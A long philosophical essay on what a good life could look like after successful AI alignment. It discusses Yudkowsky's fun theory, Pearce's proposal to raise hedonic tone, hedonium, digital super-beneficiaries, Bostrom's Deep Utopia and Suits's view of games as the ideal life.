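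Yudkowsky was worried about AI with the wrong goals. Even if alignment succeeds, people could make the same mistake by forgetting to mention variety when they write down what they want. An AI that did as they intended would presumably notice the omission, but it could not help people who had deliberately removed their own capacity for boredom.

### Repairing a paradise of perfect entertainment

Suppose everyone lives in a comfortable flat where an AI supplies whatever film, concert or game they will enjoy most at that moment. Nobody ages or falls ill. Marta moves into one of these flats after thirty years as a hospital cleaner, and she is delighted for two months.

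By autumn the entertainment has begun to blur together. It takes no effort, and although the plots are new, she learns little from them, so they are much like the game level with different colours. The AI decides what each day contains, and what happens on Monday makes no difference to Tuesday. She and her neighbours haven't needed each other since she arrived.

Difficulty is the easiest thing to change. The AI gives Marta a sailing game that she can lose, but offers to take the tiller whenever she struggles. The offer spoils the game, because a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to someone who never uses it, so the AI has to withdraw the offer.

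The challenges also need to keep teaching people new things. Once Marta can sail across the bay in any wind, crossing a second bay will teach her very little, but she could still learn from navigating by the stars or designing a hull. If her memory and understanding also improve over the decades, she can take up questions about turbulence that she couldn't have understood when she arrived.

Marta is still playing one excellent game after another, and Yudkowsky doesn't think that makes a life story. So the boat should be real. If she builds it badly, it sinks, and she loses a year's work but not her life. She also needs a crew, and the AI shouldn't manufacture ideal crewmates for her, so she has to put up with Piotr, a brilliant navigator who sulks.

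Finally, the AI has to stay out of the racing, except to enforce rules that everyone knows, such as a ban on ramming other boats, and to rescue anyone who falls in. If it adjusts the wind so that Marta wins just often enough to stay happy, the victories aren't hers. She sails against a few dozen people from her own harbour, so she has some hope of being the best at something.

Nobody had to alter Marta's mind to make her enjoy this, though she has chosen to let it grow. But she can now waste a year or quarrel with Piotr, neither of which could happen in the flat. A hedonist could object that the principles don't guarantee she feels better at the harbour than she would have felt with a more skilful entertainer. Her life also closely resembles common-sense utopia. If life under fun theory is to be better than that, most of the improvement has to come from the slow growth of her mind, which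 opens up activities that nobody today could understand or enjoy.

### Whether people could remove boredom instead

A society that could do all this could presumably also alter Marta so that she never tired of the flat. *Against Against Boredom* quotes a proposal to edit boredom out of human life once further technology is no longer worth giving up any pleasure for. The post offers a toy theory in response, in which an agent acts to keep many future states reachable. On that theory, a person content to stay on one sofa forever has lost something, even though she feels wonderful.

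A more practical reply in the discussion of *Against Against Boredom* is that people could keep the capacity for boredom and live in an interesting world, just as they could keep the ability to feel pain and live in a world where nothing hurts them. This works if the world can stay interesting, which again depends on whether novelty runs out. Another claim in the discussion is that removing boredom would make people feel better at the expense of their wellbeing, though a hedonist will reject the distinction between feeling better and being better off.

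In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky answers by appealing to what he wants: "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." On a desire theory, this is a good reason for him and the many people who want the same thing, but not for the reader of "Complex Novelty" who found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than an eternity of bliss.

He is also willing to edit minds in one case. Some twin studies suggest that genes account for as much as 80 per cent of the differences in people's happiness. At the end of "Continuous Improvement" he says that if everyone drifts back to a genetically fixed level of happiness whatever happens to them, he would delete that mechanism "without a qualm".

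People could weaken their tendency to get used to good things and still keep boredom, if the brain allows them to change one without the other. In one reader's example, a woman who reads the same book every day gets bored, whereas if she receives a new book every day and no longer feels pleased, she has got used to receiving them. Without that adaptation, she could enjoy each new book fully and would still have a reason not to reread the old one. Weakening adaptation might still have a drawback, as another reader protested that his low natural level of happiness was what made him create things.

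### Whether the principles describe everyone

The first reader to comment on "In Praise of Boredom" asked whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. Plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, as long as they get money, status and sex. They may want a new car for the status rather than for anything they could learn from it. Another reader compared people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. This reader wondered whether the first group should have to share resources equally with the second, whose increasingly complex pleasures would require far more of them.

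Someone else replied that even the contented winners probably have more variety in their lives than it seems, and would find a year that really repeated itself unbearable. This is likely true, but it supports only a much weaker principle. A man who bowls every Thursday for forty years needs different evenings, different scores and news of his friends' children, but it isn't obvious that he needs insights. Some pleasures also recover with rest, such as strawberries eaten twice a year.

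Yudkowsky is asking how boredom should work over a very long life, not how it works now, so a survey of present tastes can't settle the question. Bowling every Thursday may be fine for forty years but not for forty thousand. But he still has to explain why the bowler should become less tolerant of repetition, and he can't simply say that people naturally want to learn.

Yudkowsky thinks a good future should also offend the people who plan it. Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since his day, but parts of the present would still disgust and frighten him. If we would react to a good future in the same way, our confidence about what people will always need deserves some suspicion, including our confidence in the 31 laws.

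### Where the principles conflict

Several of the laws conflict, even for people who accept all of them. People should make their own choices, but more options can make life worse, because choosing one good thing means losing the others. Extremely tempting options are especially bad. If an addictive virtual world is always one click away, a person has to resist it constantly. Yet Yudkowsky also thinks that too much protection interferes with people who have grown strong. His compromise is to put dangerous options behind locks so difficult that anyone who can open them will understand what is inside. This assumes that self-control grows with cleverness, but many brilliant people have died from drinking.

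Challenge also conflicts with safety. *God Mode is Boring*, a LessWrong post, rates imagined societies on how interesting they are and how well their members live. One is a galaxy with intrigue, war, great art and slaves. Another is a small island with healthy people, psychedelic ceremonies and rock climbing. The island does well on both measures, so an interesting society needn't be cruel. Yudkowsky suggests that penalties for mistakes could at least be proportionate. A careless moment might leave someone with a blister from a hot stove, but not in a wheelchair for life. He leaves open whether abolishing pain altogether would be better.

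Stable rules are hard to combine with continuous improvement. If nobody manages individual lives, some people will have bad centuries, and no set of rules can guarantee that everyone's life will keep getting better. But if an AI steps in whenever someone's life stops improving, it is managing individual lives. Yudkowsky leaves the problem of meeting all his requirements at once "as an exercise to the reader".

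Having many communities with different rules would let people who love bowling and people who love proving theorems each live as they like, but it wouldn't ensure that their lives stay challenging. Someone who sails in one community could avoid the challenge by moving to an easier one whenever the sailing went badly. Preventing her from leaving would take away her freedom to choose her own future.

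## The view that feeling itself can be raised

Yudkowsky would generally rather change people's surroundings than their minds, but he would make an exception to remove a genetically fixed level of happiness. The British philosopher David Pearce makes that kind of change his main goal. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and animals, and then to make life feel better than anything people can now experience. Pearce wants to raise hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels apart from what it is about. Marta's boat might cheer her up for a while, but Pearce would rather change the biology that determines how much she can enjoy sailing.

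### Why abundance might not be enough

Pearce thinks people are discontented because discontent helped their ancestors reproduce. He told Manon Verchot in *Abolitionist Bioethics* (2014) that a serenely happy mother would typically have left fewer descendants than one who worried constantly about her children. He concludes that each person's mood tends to return to a baseline, or set point, which is much higher in some people than in others. According to *The Hedonistic Imperative*, most people would sometimes be bored, depressed or anxious even in a recreated Garden of Eden. If so, an aligned AI could give everyone a comfortable home and interesting work without changing their average mood much.

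*The hedonic treadmill and set point*, a critique of Pearce, separates this argument's claim that people get used to changes from its claim that genes fix the level of happiness they return to. People might get used to a new house even if their upbringing, not their genes, determined how cheerful they were.

Pearce overstates both claims. He told Verchot that most people return to their earlier level of happiness within six months of winning a lottery or becoming quadriplegic, but many people who become severely disabled remain less happy for years. Even if genes explain most of the differences between people's moods, as some twin studies suggest, better circumstances could still improve everyone's mood. Differences in height are also largely genetic, yet average height rose considerably once children ate better.

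Pearce needs only a more modest claim. Two people can live in identical flats, with equally good friends, and one can enjoy it all far more. A larger flat won't do much for the gloomier one, but changing her biology might.

### Wanting is not the same as liking

In one experiment, rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever to stimulate themselves for days, ignoring food and sleep. In 1995 Pearce took this as a sign of overwhelming pleasure, which he located in the brain's dopamine system.

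Research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues suggests a different interpretation. Wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems, so a smoker can crave a cigarette intensely but barely enjoy it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes wanting to a large and robust dopamine system, and liking to a small, fragile circuit with a few "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify pleasure. This may be why people feel intense desire more often than intense pleasure.

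Some of the evidence comes from experiments that *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reviews. Researchers injected an opioid-like drug at many points in one part of the rat brain and watched how the animals reacted to the taste of sugar. At a single site of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the reactions that indicate liking. It weakened them at a site further back and didn't change them elsewhere. Yet injections anywhere in the region made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual. A rat can evidently become much keener to eat without enjoying its food more.

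The lever-pressing rats may therefore have been desperate rather than blissful. A society that raised wanting by mistake could end up full of driven, busy people who hardly enjoyed anything. Pearce has since corrected himself in an interview with Ludwig Raal, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025). He said the supposed pleasure centres are probably better described as "desire centers", and he linked hedonic tone mainly to the brain's opioid system.

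He sees three ways of raising it: electrodes, drugs and genes. Electrodes repel most people. Drugs that act on the opioid system tend to be addictive, which he thinks is one reason we lack better mood drugs. He prefers editing genes, so that people are born with a higher set point. The sugar experiments make this more plausible by showing that a very local change in the brain can amplify a pleasure. But they measured rats' brief reactions to a taste, and a brain might compensate for a change that lasted a lifetime.

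### The woman who feels little pain

The best-known human example is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher who reports little pain or anxiety. Her body is unusually slow to break down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks it down. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* reports that she has both a common genetic variant that weakens this enzyme and a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison, and about three times as much of two related chemicals.

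She seems to live a normal life. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, she cries at sad films, and she has had some minor accidents with stoves but notices in time. Even a single case like hers is good evidence against the claim that nobody can function, or feel for other people, without the usual amount of suffering.

One person can't show what would happen if everybody had her genes. She has two unusual variants, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes, and someone else with both might not notice in time that a stove was burning them. Mice with little FAAH activity are less anxious but have problems with short-term memory. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* lists learning, memory, wound healing and development among the functions that the same chemical system affects, so changing it could have many side effects.

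The common variant is easier to study. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reports that, among more than 900 women who had surgery for breast cancer, the 72 with two copies of the variant were less sensitive to painful cold. This sample is much larger, but the finding is about cold, not happiness. In *Every Child is a Genetic Experiment*, Pearce asks whether two small genetic changes could remove most of the world's pain, and answers "just conceivably".

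Cameron's case suggests that people could feel much less pain and fear, but not that her happiest moments are any better than other people's. They might be, since *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* notes that chemicals of anandamide's type can enhance liking at a hotspot, but we don't know whether they do so in her.

### Gradients of bliss

Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss", in which mood still rises and falls with events, but around a far higher average. He illustrates this with a rough scale on which −10 is suicidal despair, 0 is neutral and +10 is indescribable joy. Present lives range over the whole scale. If Marta added 80 points to everything she feels, her range would run from +70 to +90.

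| What happens | Marta's mood now | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| She burns her hand on the stove | −7 | +73 |
| Piotr sulks all morning | −2 | +78 |
| An uneventful hour | 0 | +80 |
| She clears the harbour in a good wind | +6 | +86 |

The order of these events and the differences between them stay the same, so Marta still has reason to keep her hand off the stove. Her attitude to risk needn't change either. A morning with an equal chance of Piotr sulking or a good wind is worth +2 on average before the change and +82 after it, so it still beats an uneventful hour. If she chose only by how she expected to feel, she would spend her days as before.

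She would no longer feel anything below zero, and this would affect some of her choices. At −7 she would rather be unconscious, but at +73 she would rather be awake, so she might refuse an anaesthetic or resent having to sleep. Differences in mood could also be harder to notice. If people perceive mood in proportions, as Weber's law suggests for other sensations, a change of eight points would be less noticeable near +80 than near zero. Pearce could widen the range to compensate, and he suggested to Raal a range of +70 to +100.

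The scale shows how the proposal would work, but it isn't evidence that a mood of +70 is possible. Whether it is possible depends on how intense experience can become.

Some critics object that people can only appreciate good things by contrast with bad ones. Pearce replies that people with lifelong depression suffer terribly without any happiness for comparison. This doesn't quite prove that people can enjoy happiness without having suffered, but a few people are very cheerful all their lives without being manic, and they don't seem to find their happiness bland. Pearce adds that people who want contrast could have it between pleasure and greater pleasure.

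It is less certain that good feelings alone could do everything pain does now. Pearce gives the example of two lovers who respond to each other's touch. Differences in pleasure guide what they do, and none of it hurts. A burn needs a faster response than that, and someone at +73 might not bother to look at her hand. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses the question in its title, and its author remains "very confused" about the answer. Perhaps reflexes or a warning device could protect people from burns.

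Grief is harder to give up. If Piotr drowned, Marta would feel at least +70, which is far better than the happiest moment of anyone's life today. She would still have tried to save him and would still be happier if he were alive, but most people would think her reaction was badly wrong. Pearce can reply that he only wants to abolish involuntary suffering, so Marta could keep her grief if she wanted it.

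Her children would not have that choice, because parents would choose their children's settings before birth. When Pearce informally asked prospective parents what default mood they would pick for a child, the average answer was +8 or +9, and a surprising number said +10. He expects these choices to raise happiness over the generations, but concedes that people might stop once they had eliminated suffering and settle for moods within today's normal range.

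Pearce also asks people to imagine meeting aliens who have lived for ages on gradients of bliss. He doubts that many of us would urge them to bring suffering back. The thought experiment is a good way to show how much of our attachment to suffering comes from being used to it. But a widow who wouldn't wish grief on an alien might still want to keep her own.

### From constant bliss to hedonium

Pearce rejects constant maximal pleasure partly because it couldn't guide behavior. If Marta felt +90 whatever happened, she would feel just as good with her hand on the stove. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that intelligence requires sensitivity to better and worse, and that beings in uniform ecstasy would be poor at looking after themselves or the universe.

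This objection is convincing as long as people have to look after themselves. Once alignment has succeeded, though, a machine could move Marta's hand, cook her meals and maintain the building. She could then safely feel the same all day. So the practical case for gradients weakens just when people become most able to choose constant bliss. A defender of gradients would have to say that responding to the world is good for its own sake, or that people want to do it, and a strict hedonist can't accept either as a reason.

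A strict hedonist would also notice that much of Marta's brain produces no pleasure. Her eyesight and her opinions about Piotr use energy that could produce more pleasure elsewhere. If only pleasure matters, the best use of that energy is hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure from the resources used. Hedonium would not need memories or a body, and it might not contain anyone we would recognise as a person.

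Classical utilitarians aim for the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Pearce thinks this commits them to turning all the matter they can reach into hedonium, by sending out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light. He is a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to ending suffering, so he has no such duty once suffering is gone. His view has alarming implications too, and he told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering.

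Almost nobody finds hedonium attractive. Pearce suggests this is because people expect to lose themselves in it. With gradients of bliss, Marta would seem to keep her memories and most of her values, whereas if someone turned her into hedonium, the bliss wouldn't be hers. In the hedonist's defence, he points out that people rarely complain about losing their sense of self during an orgasm, or about its lasting too long. But they expect that sense to return afterwards, and might mind losing it more if they didn't.

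A hedonist can give a better answer by proposing to leave existing people alone and make hedonium from something like a lifeless asteroid, so that nobody loses a self. Hedonists say pleasure is worth something even without a person, because pain would be bad even in a creature with no memories and no idea of who it was. People who think pleasure is good only as part of somebody's life will disagree.

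The other obvious loss is variety. Gradients of bliss could include as many different experiences as people liked, but hedonium would presumably be the same everywhere, since any pattern other than the most efficient one would produce less pleasure. The hedonist answers that sameness is bad for us because it bores us, and hedonium can't get bored. This answer is consistent, but it means accepting the endlessly repeated moment that Yudkowsky gave as an example of a worthless future.

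Pearce proposes a compromise in which civilisation experiences gradients of bliss and hedonium fills the rest of the reachable universe. He expects most people not to care, just as they wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium. But they may care more about whole galaxies, because their descendants might want to use them for something else.

### Whether pleasure is as cheap as pain

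Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, introduced the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He called its opposite, matter that produces as much pain as possible, "dolorium", and asked whether a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain.

On a hedonistic view, whether a large future is good or bad could depend on how much energy it takes to produce pleasure and pain. Suppose a civilisation uses 1 per cent of its energy on hedonium, while a few cruel or reckless groups use 0.1 per cent on dolorium. If pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, there is ten times as much pleasure as pain, but if pain takes only a twentieth as much energy, there is twice as much pain as pleasure.

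People tend to assume that the worst pain is stronger than the greatest pleasure. Shulman explains this by evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds, but no single sexual encounter gains it nearly as much, so it needed fiercer pains than pleasures. The designer of an artificial mind would have no such need and could set either feeling to its maximum. Both would make similar demands on consciousness and memory, so Shulman expects by default that they would take the same resources to produce.

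A commenter on Reflective Disequilibrium objected that a body can go wrong in many more ways than it can work properly, and that pain is much easier to induce than pleasure. Shulman replied that pain evolved as a response to damage because damage is easy to detect, and that designers needn't copy this. His reply is fair, but it only removes a reason to expect pain to take fewer resources to produce than pleasure, and doesn't show that they take the same amount.

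There might also be less pleasure available than Shulman supposes. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that pleasure is mostly relief from need, in which case no feeling is better than complete contentment. Dolorium could then be agonising, while hedonium would be merely calm. This view doesn't fit ordinary experience very well. A man who wants nothing in particular can turn a corner, hear someone singing and suddenly feel much happier.

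Knutsson (2017) raises the more basic objection that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure is. He compares Shulman's question with asking whether a joule produces more units of fear or of pride. One proposal takes the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit, but it isn't clear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for optimised hardware. Knutsson also points out that a large total need not involve intense feeling. The most efficient hedonium might be an enormous number of mild pleasures, so a galaxy full of it need not contain any experience better than Marta's best afternoon at sea.

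Hedonists can answer that people weigh pleasures against pains all the time, as when someone decides that a concert is worth a cold hour in the queue. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that experiences vary along a single dimension, with pleasure on one side and pain on the other. Pearce told Plausible Futures that measuring happiness is inexact but not unscientific, and that it begins with asking people how they feel.

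These replies are good enough for gradients of bliss. Marta only has to be able to say that she feels much better than she used to, and that sailing is still better than burning her hand. Calculations about hedonium require more, because they add up pleasure and subtract pain across very different minds, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Minds that could benefit far more than people

Hedonium is an extreme case, and happy artificial minds could still think, act and have friends. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries in several ways.

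The simplest way digital minds could benefit more than humans is by needing less energy to live. In one example, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. The same energy then supports 120 times as much life, even if no digital mind is any happier than the human. Digital minds could also copy themselves quickly and outnumber people. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that this confuses how much a population benefits with how much each member does, since a large population can benefit more than a human even if none of its members does.

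Two of the other ways would make individual lives better. A designer could let a digital mind spend nearly all its time in the happy part of the human range of feeling, by weakening the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. More speculatively, the mind's range could extend to levels of bliss that no human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom think engineered pleasures might be as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

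Such minds could also be better off than humans on theories of wellbeing other than hedonism. On a desire theory, a digital mind that mainly wanted at least fourteen stars to exist would be very easy to satisfy, though some desire theorists wouldn't count so odd a desire. On an objective-list theory, digital minds might do better by knowing more than any human and having more and deeper friendships.

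For a hedonist, the value of digital minds depends on whether they can feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Pearce denies this because he thinks no ordinary digital computer can bind its separate operations into one unified experience. If he is right, a digital mind could describe bliss while feeling nothing, and hedonium made of computer chips would be worthless.

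If the super-beneficiaries can feel, most of the gain might go to them rather than to us. Changing living people as radically could take more resources, and it would raise the earlier worries about identity. A simple utilitarian calculation would then imply giving all resources to the super-beneficiaries and letting humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

Shulman and Bostrom propose giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and keeping 0.01 per cent for humans. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might still get more than 90 per cent of what they would value in having everything, because total resources would be so much larger than they are today. The arrangement would be hard to maintain once digital minds vastly outnumbered people. One suggestion is to design most of them to want to preserve it, though Shulman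 and Bostrom are unsure whether engineering consent in this way would be right.

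## The worry that a solved world leaves nothing worth doing

A society could raise everybody's mood, as Pearce hopes, and still leave people with nothing useful to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers a solved world where no practical purpose requires human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental".

Much of what people do matters to them because of what it achieves. A father cooks because his children need dinner. If a machine can cook a better dinner at no cost, they no longer need him to cook, and they eat a worse dinner if he insists. Insisting looks selfish when the stakes are higher. A surgeon who operated by hand when a machine could do it more safely would be risking a patient's life to keep her own sense of purpose. So some of the effort people now admire might do harm in a solved world.

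People would also lose a source of self-respect. In Watson's interview *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, Bostrom says that many people base their self-esteem on contributing something or looking after others, and that they could no longer do so if AI surpassed them in every field. This might apply to parents too. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* reports his view that AI would become superhuman even at child care.

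In an interview with Greenberg (2024), *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, Bostrom compared practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they give people's lives a shape. He wondered whether people without such needs might become "contented pleasure blobs".

The blobs would at least be content, and they wouldn't have to feel that anything was missing. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that a society able to produce bliss could also produce the feeling of meaning, which some people already get from the drug MDMA or mystical visions. The worry is that the feeling would be mistaken. Someone might be certain her life mattered when nothing she did made any difference. A strict hedonist can ignore this, but most people would not want to be in her position.

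### From shallow to deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy and considers it a relatively superficial problem. His solution is a leisure culture that would educate people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of training them for jobs. In a *New York Times* podcast quoted by the newsletter The AI Philosopher, he says some people already live well without working, such as young children and healthy, well-off retired people. In 2026 he told Levy, in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, that giving up half your waking hours to work you neither enjoy nor believe in is "like a partial form of slavery".

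A lot of work is drudgery, but some people would lose more than that if they no longer had to work. In an article on *Deep Utopia*, Agatonović (2025) notes that work has traditionally been a means of self-realization. A carpenter may have become the person he is largely by making staircases, and a pension won't replace that role in his life.

Greater wealth alone has not freed people from work. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that his grandchildren's generation would be four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. Bostrom told Greenberg that people now work perhaps 25 per cent less and have used most of the gain to consume more. Much of this spending goes on positional goods, which people value for outdoing one another. No amount of growth will satisfy two billionaires who each want the largest yacht.

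Such rivalry could continue after AI had taken every job. The billionaire with the smaller yacht would still want more money, but he couldn't earn it by working, because nobody would pay him for work a machine could do better and more cheaply. So shallow redundancy doesn't require people to have everything they want.

Suppose Hanna is a mountain guide who loses her clients to a machine that never misjudges the snow. She still gets up at five to train and spends her evenings studying maps, because she couldn't climb otherwise. Her days are as structured as those of a keen retired climber today.

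Deep redundancy would remove those reasons too. In Bostrom's examples, nanobots (microscopic robots) condition people's bodies while they sleep, and AI edits new knowledge and skills into their brains. Hanna would wake up fitter than years of training would have made her, already knowing every route in the Alps. If she wanted to be on a summit, a machine could quickly take her there.

Retired people and children show that people can live well without jobs, but they still have to do some things for themselves. A retired man has to walk if he wants to stay healthy and practise if he wants to play the piano, and a child has to learn to read. Nobody has yet lived in a world where no effort of any kind was necessary, so we can learn little from them about what that would be like.

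### What could remain for a climber

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. They are pleasure, richness of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and traditions. He adds them one at a time, and each gives Hanna something the earlier ones left out.

He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He told Greenberg that pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He expects that many critics of hedonism would change their minds after trying the pleasures of a solved world. They might, but a drug can also change someone's mind without her learning anything true. If pleasure were all she had, Hanna could be blissful on her sofa and never think about mountains again.

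Richness of experience gives her something to take pleasure in. Bostrom suggests that people could enjoy beauty, truth and goodness far more clearly and intensely than they can now, and he compares this to the traditional heaven in which souls contemplate God. Hanna takes the machine to the summit at dawn. With her improved mind, she can see how the ice carved the valley, and she follows the folds in the rock as a musician follows a fugue. She is no longer just sitting around feeling good, but she still hasn't done anything.

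Some activities are worth doing whether or not they are useful. Bostrom calls them autotelic, and Smith lists Bostrom's examples in a *Times of Israel* blog post on the book as building sandcastles, watching birds and engaging in witty banter. Hanna spends the morning scrambling over boulders because she likes the feel of granite and the small puzzle of where to put her foot next. A machine could do it better, but that doesn't matter to her, just as the existence of opera singers doesn't matter to a man who sings in the shower for his own enjoyment.

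Scrambling may not satisfy Hanna for long if she wants a goal. Bostrom next suggests inventing one and making the method part of it. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a golf club. If she only wanted it in the hole, she would carry it there. Similarly, Hanna can decide to climb the east ridge using only strength and knowledge she has acquired by her own efforts.

This one rule gives her a lot to do. She has to train again, because the muscles the nanobots built don't count. She has to study the route, since she has ruled out having it edited into her brain, and she has to go to bed early. She again has practical reasons for what she does throughout the week, although they all depend on a goal she chose and could drop.

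People already pursue such goals when there is an easier way. Astral Codex Ten notes that a helicopter can take people up Everest, and everyone understands why a climber doesn't use one. Machines playing a game better than people doesn't spoil it either. According to *Ce vor face oamenii dacă inteligența artificială rezolvă toate problemele?*, a Romanian summary of an article in *The Economist*, interest in chess had grown since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But today's chess players and climbers also have lives in which other people need them, so their contentment doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

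Other people can give Hanna a purpose that she didn't invent. In the simplest case, as Bostrom explained to Greenberg, one person wants another to do something herself, and the other cares about what the first wants. Suppose Hanna's brother Emil wants her to climb the ridge that their father climbed and leave his old ice axe at the top. A robot could deliver the axe, but that wouldn't make Emil any happier, so if Hanna wants to please him, she has to climb the ridge herself.

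Many purposes already depend on people doing something themselves. In Greenberg's example, even an excellent wedding speech can disappoint the couple if the speaker had an AI write it. Traditions can depend on this too, since a village that had robots dance at its festival wouldn't have kept the tradition going.

Bostrom concedes that his two-person case is "a bit hokey perhaps", and Astral Codex Ten finds one version gimmicky. In that version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a real reason to go. Emil's case is different because he wants the climb for a reason of his own, his love of his father. If he had taken up the wish only to keep Hanna busy, she could reasonably tell him to give it up, and both would be better off. A purpose that comes from other people seems most convincing when nobody created it to give someone a purpose.

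They also depend on people continuing to want one another's company. Bostrom thinks AI companions might become better friends than most humans, and he doesn't assume this would be bad. The common preference for real people could turn out to be a habit of his generation. Greenberg says it would matter a great deal to him whether a companion was conscious. Bostrom replies that people might stop thinking about it after a while, or that the companions might be conscious. If Emil came to prefer his AI companion to his sister, he might stop caring whether she climbed.

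Bostrom also suspects that there are "quiet values", which urgent needs keep people from noticing, as daylight hides the stars. Once nobody was starving or at war, people could pay more attention to honouring their ancestors or to giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is psychologically plausible, since someone in pain notices little else. But people with nothing else to do can also come to care a great deal about trivial things, so Bostrom needs some way to tell values that people had overlooked from trivial concerns that seem important only because people have time to fill.

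### Whether a chosen challenge can stay exciting

Perfect knowledge might spoil sports even if everyone keeps to the rules. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which a computer can predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he will lift in two years. The few people with the best genes then compete to follow the ideal training programme, and one of them loses because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Team games would keep a little more suspense, perhaps because nobody could predict a gust of wind. If everyone had an artificial body, the richest competitor might buy the best one, and much of the contest would be about which bodies to allow.

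This is a serious problem for elite competition, but less of one for Hanna, who isn't trying to beat anybody. Most marathon runners know they won't win and can guess their time fairly well, and they still find the race worth running. Hanna can also choose not to look at the prediction. It might bother her that the computer could predict to the minute when she would reach the top, but she would still have to get there.

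Some climbers would say that an ascent doesn't count if a machine will catch them whenever they slip. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended and anyone who dies stays dead. Astral Codex Ten likes this idea better than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen if a climber lies dying in a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but that would bring back the protection she wanted to do without. It is harder to decide whether the law should allow zones without a safe word.

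Few climbers would have to go that far. Most climbers today are glad that mountain rescue exists, and they don't think it makes reaching the summit worthless. Hanna needs a real chance of failing, and she can have one even if she is very unlikely to die.

### Games as the best kind of life

Bostrom treats games as one of several things that could occupy people in a solved world. The philosopher Bernard Suits went much further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that an ideal life would consist of playing games. The book is a dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper of Aesop's fable.

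He defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In his longer definition, a game has four elements:

- There is a goal that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as being at the top of a mountain.
- The player may use only certain means to reach it.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

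Hanna's climb has all four. She wants to be at the top, she may use only her own strength and knowledge, she has ruled out the machine that would get her there faster, and she accepts this restriction because without it there would be no climb.

Suits then imagined a world where people could have any good they wanted, including knowledge, without effort. Nobody there would need to do anything for its result. People who still wanted to strive would have to choose obstacles they could avoid, which by his definition is playing a game. He concluded that people who had solved all their problems would play games, and that games are therefore the ultimate purpose of solving problems.

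One of Suits's characters wants to build houses in this world, although it already has all the houses anyone could want. Another wants to do science, although machines can retrieve every answer. Suits lets them both carry on. The builder ignores the ready-made houses, and the scientist doesn't look up the answers, just as someone doing a crossword doesn't turn to the solution. Both are playing games, but they spend their days much as builders and scientists do now.

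Suits's argument leaves out worthwhile things we do without striving, such as spending an evening with an old friend or listening to a string quartet. He may be right that striving in his utopia would have to take the form of games, but it doesn't follow that an ideal life would consist of striving.

He also saw that people might hate it. The Grasshopper foresees a time when most people can't bear to think that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that long-solved scientific problems still need solving, and eventually they ban the machines. A solved world might therefore be unstable, because people who need to believe that their work is necessary may be willing to make it necessary.

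John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, developed Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most people would be better off without jobs, but he worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. In a cyborg utopia, people would merge with machines to keep up and remain useful. In a virtual utopia, people would leave the serious work to machines and put their energy into low-stakes pursuits. He prefers the virtual utopia, which need not involve computer simulation. A chess club would count.

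Danaher's main reason is that much of an activity's value lies in the process. People can develop skill, make friends and show good character in a game, whatever the result is worth. Suppose Hanna meets an exhausted stranger on the ridge. He could call the machine and be perfectly safe, but that would end his climb. Hanna shows real generosity if she shares his load so that he can finish, because she may then miss a summit she cares about reaching.

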